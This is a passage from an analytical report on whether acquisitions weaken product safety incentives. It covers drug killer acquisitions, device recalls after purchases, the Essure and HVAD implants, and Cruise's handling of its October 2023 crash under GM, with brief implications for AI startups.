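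The main analysis measures how each project's activity changed after the purchase, then compares that change between overlapping and other projects. After a purchase, the adjusted yearly chance of development was 13.4 percent for overlapping projects, 23.4 percent lower than the 17.5 percent for other projects. The two groups did not differ significantly in the three years before the purchase.

Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the gap. It was larger among startups with a single drug, which is evidence against the idea that buyers kept the best of a startup's many projects and dropped the rest. Only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did produced fewer patents afterward, which suggests that buyers weren't after the staff. Overlapping companies did not sell for less, as they would have if their drugs were already failing. The gap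 appeared only where few competing drugs were on the market, which is where a buyer has the most to lose from a new one.

Purchases of overlapping companies also clustered just below the price at which the parties had to notify US antitrust authorities. Of the drugs in deals up to 5 percent below that threshold, 1.8 percent reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent just above it. Few deals fall so close to the threshold, so these percentages are less certain than the main result.

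The estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of acquisitions are killer acquisitions is inferred from the gap in development rates, not from a count of known cases. If some buyers of overlapping projects stop all work and the rest continue at the normal rate of 17.5 percent, then 23.4 percent of these buyers must have stopped to bring the average down to 13.4 percent. Overlapping projects make up 22.7 percent of acquired projects, so killer acquisitions make up 5.3 percent (23.4 percent of 22.7 percent). The 7.4 percent figure assumes that the remaining projects would have continued at 19.9 percent, the rate for projects that were not acquired. The range amounts to 46 to 63 acquisitions a year.

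The study measures whether work on a drug continues, not whether the drug is safe. A project looks equally inactive whether the buyer stopped it to protect its own product or because it found that the drug damages the liver. Companies reported ending only 14 percent of the projects, so the researchers had to infer most stops from a lack of activity.

Killer acquisitions at this rate would do little to discourage safety work. If 6 percent of buyers in the founder's example planned to close the product, the founder's savings would fall from $1.28 million to $1.21 million. The effect on a drug startup may be even smaller. A drug that has done well in trials threatens a rival more, so good safety results can raise the price even when the buyer doesn't plan to sell the drug.

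### A European evaluation and a study of drug launches

*Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the European Commission, began with 6,315 drug industry deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research agreements as well as acquisitions. The researchers could identify the drugs involved in 3,193 of them from public information. In 240 deals, the companies had overlapping drugs, and in 183 of those they later stopped developing at least one. The evaluation generally counted a drug as stopped if development had been inactive for at least two years and had not resumed. The researchers set aside stops that seemed to have a technical or clinical reason, such as difficulty recruiting patients, and checked some of the rest by hand. That left 89 deals, or 37 percent of the 240, that they thought deserved further scrutiny.

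Most drugs that enter trials fail whoever owns them, and the count of 183 stops does not compare the acquired drugs with similar ones that nobody bought. In about half of the 183 deals, the stop had an apparent reason other than the deal, so a stopped project is weak evidence that the buyer meant to remove a competitor. The 89 deals are only suspected cases. Buccirossi and colleagues concluded that public information usually can't establish whether a buyer had that motive, and that investigators would need the companies' internal documents.

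The European count is much lower than the American estimate. The 89 deals amount to about 18 a year, of which only 3.4 were mergers or acquisitions. Part of the difference arises because the evaluation left out drugs that had not reached human trials and could not identify the drugs in half the deals. Buccirossi and colleagues consider their overall conclusions consistent with those of Cunningham and colleagues.

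Al-Chanati and colleagues, who work at the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research, give a more favourable account of acquisitions. They followed 33,099 drug projects that began between 1995 and 2024 and counted how many reached the US market. Of the 1,144 projects whose owner was bought during development, 7.7 percent reached the market, compared with 3.9 percent of the others. Adjusting for the disease, the type of drug and other characteristics reduced the 7.7 percent to 5.9 percent. The researchers suggest that large buyers provide money and experience that small companies lack. In support, they found that 9.2 percent of small companies' projects reached the market if the buyer had launched a drug before, compared with 3.3 percent if it had not.

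Selection could explain much of this. A project has to survive long enough for somebody to buy it, whereas many of the unsold projects failed early. The adjustments include the year in which a project began but not the trial phase it had reached. Large buyers may also choose better projects. A separate analysis, meant to reduce that problem, covers only projects bought within three years of their start, when their prospects are harder to judge. Large buyers brought 7.1 percent of these projects to market, compared with 2.9 percent for small buyers. This makes the comparison between buyers more convincing, but not the one between sold and unsold projects. The study also classed only 3.5 percent of projects as acquired, far below the 22 percent in Cunningham and colleagues' data, so some sold projects may be in the wrong group.

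Both studies could be right about different buyers, since more than three-quarters of acquired projects in the earlier study did not overlap with the buyer's own. But even those projects were slightly less active after the purchase than projects nobody bought. Buccirossi and colleagues also cite a previous study for the Commission that found no sign that acquisitions speed up development. The launch figures are slightly better evidence about safety than the activity figures, because a drug that reaches the market has passed the FDA's review, but neither study followed patients afterward.

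### Whether small companies push weak drugs forward

If a startup has only one promising drug, its managers may keep developing it after discouraging results because stopping could end the company. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, describe this with a simple model. Suppose that a successful Phase II trial would make a drug worth $100 million, the trial costs $20 million, and the company could get $5 million by giving up and selling the compound. The trial is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 25 percent, but a manager who would pay $10 million to keep the company alive will go ahead even if the chance is only 15 percent.

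They tested the idea on 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. Small companies (those with revenue of $30 million or less) moved 61.4 percent of their drugs to Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3 percent for established companies. In Phase II, tumors shrank in about 6 percent of the small companies' patients, compared with 12 percent of the established companies' patients. Of the drugs that moved quickly to Phase II, the FDA eventually approved 8.5 percent of the small companies' and 28.6 percent of the established companies'.

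Small companies with plenty of cash accounted for most of the difference:

| Company | Drugs moved to Phase II within two years | Of those, moved to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 63 of 139 (45.3%) | 22 of 63 (34.9%) |
| Small, with less than $30 million in cash | 28 of 55 (50.9%) | 7 of 28 (25.0%) |
| Small, with more cash | 31 of 41 (75.6%) | 1 of 31 (3.2%) |

Guedj and Scharfstein reason that a company short of cash has to persuade outsiders to pay for the next trial, and outsiders will refuse if the drug looks poor. They also checked whether small companies were instead taking bigger risks for bigger rewards, but differences in the drugs' novelty and market size did not explain the result.

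Reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation. Only 8 of the small companies' 96 drugs reached Phase III within these time limits, compared with 22 of the established companies' 139. If the small companies had started with equally good drugs and merely tested more of them, their share should have been at least as large. Their drugs may have been weaker to begin with, or the companies may have lacked the money or skill for the largest trials. An earlier study by Danzon and colleagues attributed a similar pattern to large companies' greater experience.

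The result suggests that companies with more to lose aren't always more careful. Assets give a company a reason to avoid lawsuits, but spare cash also lets its managers continue with a product that outsiders would no longer fund. A sale to a company with many projects could correct this, because the buyer's managers can drop a weak drug without losing their jobs. That may be why acquired projects become less active even when they don't overlap with the buyer's own.

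Guedj and Scharfstein left out private companies' drugs, so they did not test how venture investors affect these decisions. They suggest that investors who pay in stages can refuse to fund a weak drug, but may also push it into a later trial if that makes the company easier to list on the stock market. The second possibility is close to the discouragement claim, since the prospect of an exit would lead a company to ignore a bad result.

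### Bought and licensed drugs

Akerlof's used-car reasoning suggests that companies will sell their worst drugs and keep the best. Raw failure rates are a poor test of this. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (Arora et al., 2009) points out that companies choose which compounds to put into trials, partly for commercial reasons. A company that tests only its most promising compounds will have a high success rate even if it is no better than others at developing drugs.

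Studies of licensing, in which a company buys the right to develop a drug without buying the company that owns it, give mixed results. A study by Guedj, cited in Guedj and Scharfstein, found that large companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II if they were developing it with a small partner than if it was their own. The partnered drugs were also more likely to fail in Phase II. This suggests that a large company's money and expertise don't always correct a small company's optimism.

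The quality of a purchase also depends on how carefully the buyer chose it. *Rushed Innovation* reports that large drug companies license more drugs from others in the year after one of their own fails in Phase III, which leaves little time to find and inspect them. According to ACRP's *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020), a summary of the research for clinical trial professionals, these drugs were about 10 percent less likely to reach the market than drugs licensed under normal conditions. Hurried contracts and weaker due diligence may be the causes. Because the research compares two groups of licensed drugs, it doesn't show that licensed drugs are worse than those developed in-house.

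*Dusting Off the Old Ones* (Hammoudeh, Krieger and Xu, 2023) found that drugs that large companies licensed to startups were more likely to win approval than similar drugs that large companies kept or licensed to one another. This is hard to reconcile with the view that small companies are generally worse at choosing or developing drugs. Al-Chanati and colleagues found that small companies' drugs did better with large buyers, so in both studies drugs did well after moving to a company that was willing to pay for them. The new company may have improved the drugs' chances, or it may have picked good drugs.

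Bought drugs are thus not clearly worse as a rule. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a buyer with its own similar drug is less likely to be fooled, because it understands the science and the market. But that buyer also has the strongest reason to stop the project. The company best able to recognize a startup's careful work may therefore also be the one most likely to shelve its product.

### What carries over to AI

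Most AI startups can sell a product without passing any required trial, and a buyer can keep selling it untested, so a startup's safety results are worth money only to buyers that have their own reasons to want them. Leaving safety work to the buyer is also riskier in AI than in drug development, because an untested AI agent may serve customers for years before its maker is acquired, while a drug stays off the market until somebody pays for its trials.

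A law that required AI startups to test their products would make the results easier to sell. The results would perhaps be less valuable than those of drug trials, because an AI company may change its model every few months, while a drug's active compound stays the same after the trial. A public registry of tests could help even if testing weren't required, because a startup that ran ten evaluations could no longer show buyers only the best one.

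The estimate that 5 to 7 percent of drug acquisitions are made to end a project should not be applied to AI. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, compared with drug startups, technology startups have weaker patent protection and staff who matter more to buyers. Buyers who only want the engineers probably close more products in AI than in drug development. Closing an AI product can also leave risks in copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a drug in development has no users outside its trials.

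Guedj and Scharfstein's finding about cash is more likely to apply to AI startups, because it depends on managers' motives rather than drug regulation. An AI startup with one product and a large recent investment also has reason to continue after a disappointing safety test. In the cancer study, nearly all the weak drugs from cash-rich small companies were stopped after Phase II, before they could reach ordinary patients. An AI startup could launch its product despite a similar result. This inference is based on 96 drugs from small companies, and it would be stronger if researchers could follow AI products from their first safety tests through to a sale.

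## Medical devices: recalls after acquisitions

The drug studies follow a product until it reaches the market or its owner abandons it. Medical device records also cover products already on the market, because the FDA tracks recalls, which include repairs and corrected labels as well as removals. Researchers can match these recalls to the companies that developed and bought each device, so they provide some of the most direct statistical evidence on how safe products are after an acquisition. But manufacturers start nearly all recalls voluntarily, so the numbers also depend on how willing each company is to act.

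### Clearance and full approval

*Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) describes the two main routes to the US market. The easier one is 510(k) clearance, which is based on similarity to an existing device and usually requires no clinical trial. J&J had expected to use this route for Auris's robot. Full approval, formally called premarket approval, is for devices that keep patients alive or could seriously injure them, and normally requires clinical trials. A simple catheter would typically need only clearance, while a heart implant made of new materials would need full approval.

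Some defects remain undiscovered even after full approval. Suppose 1 in 1,000 heart pumps has a fault that can stop it. A trial of 300 patients has a 74 percent chance of including no faulty pump, but once surgeons have implanted 20,000 pumps, about 20 patients will have a faulty one. A part that wears out after six years will pass a two-year trial of any size. If the founders sell the company before a fault is discovered, the buyer has to deal with it.

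Manufacturers also keep changing their devices after approval, and they report these changes to the FDA in filings called supplements. Medtech Insight's *Study: Recall Risk Tied To Device Modifications* describes research by Jonathan Durbin and colleagues on 373 fully approved devices, which had 10,776 supplements, or about 29 each. Only about 1.2 percent of the supplements were of a type that requires new clinical tests. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of recall. At that rate, three more supplements a year would correspond to about twice the risk.

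Durbin and colleagues could not establish that the changes caused the recalls, since a manufacturer may modify a device because it already has problems. But buyers often modify an acquired device for other reasons, such as to move production to their own factories or to use some of their own parts. An acquisition could therefore lead to more recalls even if the founders had tested the original device thoroughly.

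### How long buyers wait

Most device startups that are acquired already have a product on the market. In *Acquisition of new technology firms*, a doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, Fischer (2019) followed 119 small companies that brought new types of high-risk device to the US market between 1985 and 2010. Other companies acquired 86 of them, 74 after the FDA had approved the startup's device. On average, the acquisition came 6.57 years after approval.

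Fischer's interviews help explain the wait. A manager at one frequent acquirer said the company very rarely bought a product before development was complete. A manager at another said its board had no interest in companies with revenue below $10 million to $20 million. Approval reduces the risk that the technology will fail, and sales show that doctors want it. In the statistical analysis, the chance of an acquisition rose once the FDA approved the first device of a new type, but a company's own approval had no significant effect. Fischer suggests that buyers can judge later devices by comparing them with the first.

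Because of this timing, the transfer claim applies less to devices than to drugs. A device startup usually has to complete the required trials itself, because few buyers will take over before approval. Any remaining fault may then injure patients for years before a richer company buys the startup. But the buyer can examine years of complaints and sales if the startup kept good records. Founders who expect to wait six years for a buyer also have more reason to worry that a fault will emerge before they sell.

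Fischer's sample includes only companies whose devices won approval, so it leaves out startups that ran poor trials and failed. It also contains no measure of safety spending. The study can show when companies are acquired, but not whether founders who hoped to be acquired tested less.

### Recalls at companies that buy others

*Transplant Rejection?*, by Jongsoo Kim, found that US device companies that made more acquisitions had more recalls. Recalls were more common when the acquisitions were less related to the buyer's core technology. Acquired products were also more likely to have serious recalls. The FDA puts recalls into three classes, from Class I, where the defect has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, to Class III, where harm is unlikely.

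*Fast or Furious?* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2020) found more recalls among larger acquirers and those that spent more on research. Recalls of acquired products also took longer to resolve. The published abstracts of this research give no sample sizes or effect sizes, so they don't show whether an acquisition raises the risk of a recall by 5 percent or doubles it.

A project description from Hong Kong Baptist University, where Kim works, proposes two causes. One is adverse selection, as in Akerlof's used-car market. The other is trouble after the purchase, when engineers leave or the two companies fail to coordinate. If adverse selection is the main cause, the fault existed before the sale, and the founder may have skipped the work that would have prevented it. Trouble after the purchase can make even a careful founder's product less safe.

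Later work supports the second explanation. Kim, Shin and Lee (2023), in *Negative consequences of being acquired on new product quality*, found that new products from companies that had already been acquired were more likely to fail. The founders had sold by then, although they may have begun some of the designs. The risk also depended on whether the acquired company kept its chief executive, whether its new product used the buyer's components, and how much experience the buyer had with acquisitions. These factors concern how the buyer manages the company, which founders can't control through earlier testing.

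The result about unrelated purchases fits both explanations, because a heart device company is better than a maker of hip implants both at inspecting a heart pump before buying it and at running the business afterward. In the founder's example, a buyer from the same field would be more likely to notice missing safety work (a higher d), so a founder who expects such a buyer has more reason to do the work.

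### Other reasons for more recalls

A buyer's larger sales force could produce more recalls without making the device more dangerous. Suppose a startup sells 500 pumps a year and 1 in 1,000 has a fault. It sells one faulty pump every two years, and may dismiss a single failure as bad luck. If a buyer increases sales to 5,000 a year at the same fault rate, it will sell five faulty pumps a year and is much more likely to see a pattern.

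Large buyers may also report faults more fully because they have staff who specialize in FDA rules. This would explain more recalls but not more serious ones, because reporting minor faults that the startup would have ignored should make the average recall less serious. However, buyers may prefer to acquire implants and other devices whose failures are serious whoever owns them. A fair test would compare acquired devices with similar devices that were not acquired, count recalls per device in use, and separate faults in the original design from those the buyer introduced.

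Companies that make many acquisitions also differ from other companies. Thirumalai and Sinha's *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* found, using data from 2002 to 2005, that companies that focused on research and developed a broader range of products were more likely to have recalls. These may well be the companies that buy the most startups. Recalls became less likely as a company gained experience with them, so an established buyer may bring useful knowledge to a startup that has never had a recall.

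Experience may matter in other kinds of deals too. In *Beneficial, Harmful, or Both?*, Bendig, Hensellek and Schulte (2024) studied large US companies that invested in startups or formed alliances. The likelihood of a recall first rose with the amount of this activity, then fell at higher levels. Companies may learn to handle outside technology, or those that handle it badly may stop before reaching those levels.

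Recall counts also depend on how managers choose to handle a fault. Claims Journal's *Forgoing Recalls, Med Device Firms Sometimes Use Doctors to Screen for Defects* (2018) describes a behavioral study that found managers may rely on doctors to spot visible defects instead of issuing a recall. Some managers also seemed reluctant to start a recall before they understood the cause of the defect, partly because waiting can reduce the cost of the recall. Finding the cause will probably take longer if the engineers who designed an acquired device have left. That could help explain why recalls of acquired products take longer to resolve, and it means that a company with few recalls may still be slow to respond to faults.

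### Whether recalls cost enough to deter companies

If recalls were very expensive for manufacturers, acquirers would pay more for a device that was unlikely to be recalled. Thirumalai and Sinha found no statistically significant average stock market penalty for recalls, although they had expected one. The financial effect varied with a company's range of products, sales, growth prospects and debt, so an average across manufacturers is a poor guide to what a recall would cost a startup with one product.

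A small penalty for the buyer weakens the founder's incentive as well. In the founder's example, the owner bears half of the harm from an accident. If it bore only a tenth, a buyer that noticed the missing safety work would expect the risk to cost it $0.8 million. It would take that much off the price and leave the fault in place, because a retrofit would cost $3 million. The founder's savings from doing the work would fall from $1.28 million to $0.40 million, far below the $2 million the work costs.

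Recalls can also hurt a company in ways that its stock price may not reflect at the time. Ball and colleagues examined device approvals and recalls from 2003 to 2015 and found that a company's recalls slowed its later product development, mainly for the type of product recalled. After a recall, the company's rivals developed incremental improvements faster, including in neighboring product areas. For example, Guidant recalled several of its best-selling implantable defibrillators in 2005 after patients died. It did not submit its next new model to the FDA for six years, while Medtronic and St. Jude Medical submitted new models in quick succession.

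These delays give a buyer a reason to care about faults in the product it is buying, especially if it plans to develop several later versions of the device. But the buyer can reward a careful founder only if it can estimate the risk of a recall before paying. The histories of two implants, Essure and HVAD, show how difficult that can be.

| | Essure | HVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Type of device | Permanent birth control | Heart pump |
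| Full FDA approval | November 2002 | November 2012 |
| Purchase | Bayer bought Conceptus in June 2013 | Medtronic bought HeartWare in August 2016 |
| Approximate price | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| End of US sales | December 2018 | June 2021 |

### Bayer and the Essure implant

Essure was a set of small coils that doctors placed in a woman's fallopian tubes to block them. Its developer, Conceptus, had sold it in the United States for more than ten years when Bayer bought the company. Before the sale, in January 2011, FDA inspectors cited Conceptus for failing to report some complaints, including cases in which a coil had perforated an organ. A buyer that relied on the company's official reports could therefore have underestimated the device's problems.

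Many more complaints became public after the purchase. RAPS's *FDA Updates on Essure Postmarketing Study* says thousands of patients reported problems such as abdominal pain, irregular bleeding and unplanned pregnancies. The FDA held a public meeting of outside experts in September 2015. In February 2016, it announced that Essure would carry a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, and ordered Bayer to compare the implant with surgical sterilization.

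Bayer kept selling Essure in the United States for almost three more years. In April 2018, the FDA restricted sales to doctors who agreed to go through a checklist of risks with each patient. Three months later, Bayer announced that it would stop US sales at the end of the year, having already stopped them elsewhere. According to *Company to Halt US Sales of Essure Device*, Bayer said it was acting "for business reasons" and still considered the product safe and effective. MedTech Dive reports that Bayer was facing thousands of lawsuits by then.

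The study comparing Essure with surgery began to produce results only in 2020. According to the FDA, early data showed that women with Essure had higher rates of chronic pain, abnormal bleeding and further gynecological surgery, but similar pregnancy rates. Neither Conceptus nor Bayer had this evidence when they agreed on a price, because nobody required the study until more than 13 years after approval. The end of sales made the study smaller than planned, so the FDA extended each patient's follow-up from three years to five.

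Bayer paid most of the cost of the lawsuits. In August 2020, it announced that it would pay about $1.6 billion, more than it had paid for the company, to settle roughly 90 percent of nearly 39,000 claims, without admitting wrongdoing. The US Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* was a serious obstacle to the claims because it held that full FDA approval blocks many injury claims under state law. A buyer in 2013 could reasonably have expected the ruling to limit its liability, so it would have had less reason to demand a lower price.

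Essure is weak evidence for the discouragement claim. Conceptus was a listed company that sold the implant for a decade before the purchase, so it had its own reasons to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Its failure to report some complaints may have had nothing to do with a future sale. The case is better evidence that a buyer may be unable to see a product's faults even after years of sales.

### Medtronic and the HVAD heart pump

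HeartWare's problems were much easier to see before the sale. Its only commercial product was the HVAD, a pump that surgeons implanted in people with severe heart failure. In June 2014, the FDA sent HeartWare a warning letter about quality controls at its Florida factory. The following year, HeartWare's own trial found that nearly 30 percent of patients with an HVAD had a stroke within two years, compared with about 12 percent of those with a rival pump. The company had also carried out several recalls before Medtronic bought it in 2016.

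Medtronic may have believed that it could fix the problems, or that the price already reflected them. Bad news about HeartWare's products had sharply lowered its share price in the year before the purchase, so its shareholders had lost money before any buyer made an offer. This gives some support to the view that founders and investors lose money when safety problems become public before an acquisition.

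The transfer claim holds only if the buyer fixes such problems soon after the purchase, but the pump's faults continued. In December 2020, Medtronic recalled some pumps that might fail to start or restart. On June 3, 2021, it stopped all sales and told doctors to stop implanting the device. FDA's *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021) cites a higher risk of death and neurological problems, and the chance that a pump would stop and fail to restart. According to Physician's Weekly, the evidence of higher risk came from a growing number of studies comparing HVAD patients with patients who had other pumps.

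MDedge's *Medtronic yanks Heartware VAD, calls for halt to new implants* reports 106 complaints between January 2009 and April 2021 about HVAD pumps that restarted late or not at all. Fourteen of the complaints involved deaths, according to HCPLive's *Medtronic Halts Sale of HVAD System*. The count begins more than seven years before Medtronic bought HeartWare and isn't broken down by year, so it can't show whether the pumps became less reliable under Medtronic or the company inherited the fault. The HVAD accounts for 26 of the 193 recalls, or 13 percent, in the study by Durbin and colleagues.

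Ownership by a large company may have made it easier to withdraw the pump. Withdrawing it would have cost HeartWare nearly all its revenue, whereas Medtronic had many other products. Guedj and Scharfstein's cancer study likewise suggests that managers with several projects can more easily abandon a bad one. Yet Medtronic took almost five years to withdraw the pump, and by then doctors had other pumps to offer their patients.

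People who already had the pump remained at risk after it was withdrawn. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) advised against precautionary removal, and the company had to keep supplying replacement parts. An acquirer of an AI startup would face a similar difficulty with copies of a model that customers had already downloaded.

Medtronic recorded charges of more than $700 million for ending HVAD sales, including the lost value of what it had bought and the cost of supporting patients. HeartWare's former shareholders, who were paid in 2016, did not have to return any money, and Conceptus's shareholders also kept what Bayer had paid them. HeartWare and Conceptus were both publicly traded, and buyers of publicly traded companies can rarely hold back part of the price for later claims.

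The usual protections in a private sale might not have helped much either. Olympus could return Taewoong because it found the data problems within weeks. Essure's boxed warning came 32 months after Bayer bought its maker, and Medtronic stopped selling the HVAD 57 months after buying HeartWare. Sellers' assurances in smaller private deals usually expire much sooner. Under such terms, the founders of either company would have been free of most claims long before their product left the market.

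## Cruise under General Motors

Bayer and Medtronic bought companies whose devices were already on the market, but the self-driving car startup Cruise had about 40 engineers and years of development ahead when General Motors (GM) took control of it in 2016. GM had a century of experience making cars, a product safety department, and oversight from a regulator that could investigate defects in its vehicles. If large buyers generally supply the safety discipline that startups lack, GM should have been well placed to do so at Cruise, because it had more than seven years before Cruise's worst accident.

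### The purchase and Cruise's independence

Cruise was three years old when GM bought a majority of its shares in March 2016. According to Mathews's *In a single night* (2024), GM paid in cash and its own shares, at a price that valued Cruise at $1 billion. Later that year, a GM executive said that Cruise had appealed to GM partly because it tested its cars on the crowded streets of San Francisco. The founders, Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan, stayed on and became senior directors at GM. Cruise's staff doubled within a year and eventually reached nearly 4,000, and GM put more than $10 billion into the company.

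Cruise did not start a driverless ride service until September 2021, so it probably did most of the relevant engineering under GM's ownership. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether founders neglect safety before a sale. It is a better test of the transfer claim, under which the acquirer will add whatever safety work is missing.

GM had the power to direct Cruise. It owned about 80 percent of the company by 2022, its executives held four of the seven board seats, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired the board. Cruise reported its mileage and all major incidents to GM, and GM's head of product safety met regularly with Cruise's senior leaders. But GM let those leaders run daily operations, including legal affairs, communications and dealings with regulators. When GM (2022) announced it was increasing its stake, Vogt said Cruise would remain "an independent company working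 alongside GM."

### SoftBank's conditional investment

In May 2018, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion for 19.6 percent of Cruise, valuing the company at about $11.5 billion. *SoftBank Will Invest $2.25 Billion in GM's Self-Driving Car Unit Cruise* (Korosec, 2018) reports that SoftBank would pay $900 million at closing and the other $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were ready for commercial deployment. GM added $1.1 billion. The companies hoped to launch a ride service in 2019.

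Cruise opened driverless rides to the public only in February 2022. It then announced that SoftBank would pay the $1.35 billion, according to Robotics 24/7. Weil, SoftBank's law firm, describes the condition for the payment as "achieving commercial deployment," and it was debatable whether Cruise had met it. Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank's $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise* states that in March Cruise had yet to deploy its cars in a ride-sharing business. Cruise did not charge for driverless rides until June.

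GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion in March 2022 and, according to a securities filing by GM (2022), would also invest the second installment of $1.35 billion in SoftBank's place. SoftBank more than doubled its $900 million in less than four years. It is unclear whether SoftBank ever agreed that the cars were ready.

This payment probably did little to make Cruise launch too soon, since Korosec mentions no deadline for it. If there was none, an extra month of testing would have cost Cruise about $11 million (the interest on $1.35 billion at 10 percent a year), and Cruise could turn to GM if it ran short of cash. Cruise also did not launch in 2019, despite the promise of the money. But the condition on the payment apparently did little to protect the public, because there is no mention in the published accounts of an outside body that had to certify the cars as safe.

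### How employees sold their shares

Cruise's employees had expected to sell their shares after a stock market listing. Dan Ammann, a GM veteran who became Cruise's chief executive in 2019, disagreed with Barra about when that should happen. He left at the end of 2021, and Vogt replaced him. *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022) presents the SoftBank deal as the likely end of Cruise's hopes for greater independence from GM. Vogt called a listing a "major distraction," according to NBC Bay Area.

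GM agreed to buy the employees' shares instead. The program covered share awards worth about $4 billion, including some that Cruise had not yet granted, and GM expected to spend $1 billion to $1.5 billion on it in 2022. Cruise also dropped its requirement that an event such as a listing take place before employees fully owned their shares. In Cruise's *A new kind of equity program* (2022), Vogt explains that current and former employees could sell once a quarter at a price based on an independent valuation. He expected the value to grow "as we continue to successfully deploy and scale our technology."

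For employees, this was like having a small exit every three months. Anyone who sold in the summer of 2023 lost nothing on those shares when Cruise had its worst accident that October. A former employee told Mathews that GM's offer fell from around $25 a share at the end of 2023 to $11 or $12 in early 2024, a loss of about $135,000 for someone who had kept 10,000 shares.

A safety failure therefore reduced the value of employees' shares once it became public. Before then, careful work could raise that value only if the appraiser noticed it. Regular sales probably still gave employees more reason to be careful than a single cash sale would have, because those who stayed had more shares to sell later.

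### Expansion before the crash

Cruise began offering public rides within two months of Ammann's departure, and its employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One told Mathews they were not, describing cars that froze in the middle of intersections and could not detect objects close to the ground. Another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly, with billions of miles of simulation, trials on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. This employee added that after the launch Cruise reduced or stopped the fleet over even small problems.

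Both could be right, because Cruise had only a few cars on the road at first. People who worked there said Vogt became focused on growth in 2023. One person described an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of that year and said Vogt was making deployment decisions on the fly at night. Cruise said publicly that it planned to reach $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

### The crash of October 2, 2023

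On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour with her underneath.

The engineering firm Exponent later investigated the cause. According to Cruise's summary, Exponent found that the car mistook the collision for a side impact and therefore tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car also did not recognize that it was already in the outermost lane. A month after the crash, Cruise said it had developed a software update that would have kept the car still. The retrofit cost was therefore probably low once Cruise knew about the fault, but Cruise learned of it only after its car had injured someone.

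The most detailed account of the following days is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director, Matt Wood, told colleagues in a 77-member online channel that the car had stopped and then driven on. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where participants discussed the movement. The crisis team received a 45-second video showing the dragging at 6:28, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. Quinn Emanuel concludes that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met any regulators.

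Early that afternoon, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given Cruise's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare event. By evening, the two had closed the crisis team's "war room," although some employees worried that nobody had scheduled another meeting.

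Cruise's record was too short to support Vogt's confidence. This was the first pedestrian injury in just over five million miles of driving. At the 95 percent confidence level, that record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one injury in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The engineers also had reason for concern because every car with the same software might respond the same way to a person on the ground.

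### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise met four groups of officials on October 3. Its employees planned to play the 45-second video at each meeting and wait for questions, without mentioning the dragging themselves. Wood played the video from his home computer, which had a poor internet connection.

| Officials | What they saw | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
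| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A video that froze or went blank | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Disputed; the DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped | No |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times | Yes, after officials asked about it |

Cruise's staff understood that the dragging mattered. Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting record a senior lawyer calling it the "biggest issue candidly." NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the DMV did not get a copy until October 13. Cruise's communications team kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after senior members of the team knew this was false.

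NHTSA also requires written reports that describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise made a paralegal mainly responsible for these. The first report, on October 3, and the second, a week later, left out the dragging. The paralegal did not know about it when he filed the first, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed the second. Only the third report, on November 3, included the dragging. Cruise's chief legal officer asked for that change after speaking with GM. When one of his lawyers argued that it was unnecessary, further urging from GM helped settle the disagreement.

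This is the clearest example of GM improving Cruise's conduct, but GM acted late. On October 6, four days before Cruise filed its second incomplete report, *Forbes* reported a local politician's account of the dragging. GM could have asked then whether Cruise had told NHTSA. By the time GM pressed for a fuller report, the DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of withholding the information.

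Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's employees intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. This conclusion warrants caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for both Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and reported evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

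The report excludes the safety of Cruise's cars and its safety processes, so it cannot settle whether Cruise tested its cars enough. Its limited scope matters even more for judging GM. Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not discuss GM's, and contains almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. A footnote in the report states that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM," without explaining who chose that arrangement or whether anyone at GM questioned it.

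### Penalties, job cuts and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, the same day Barra promoted Cruise's expansion plans to financial analysts. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 of its driving systems to correct the fault. Vogt and Kan resigned in November.

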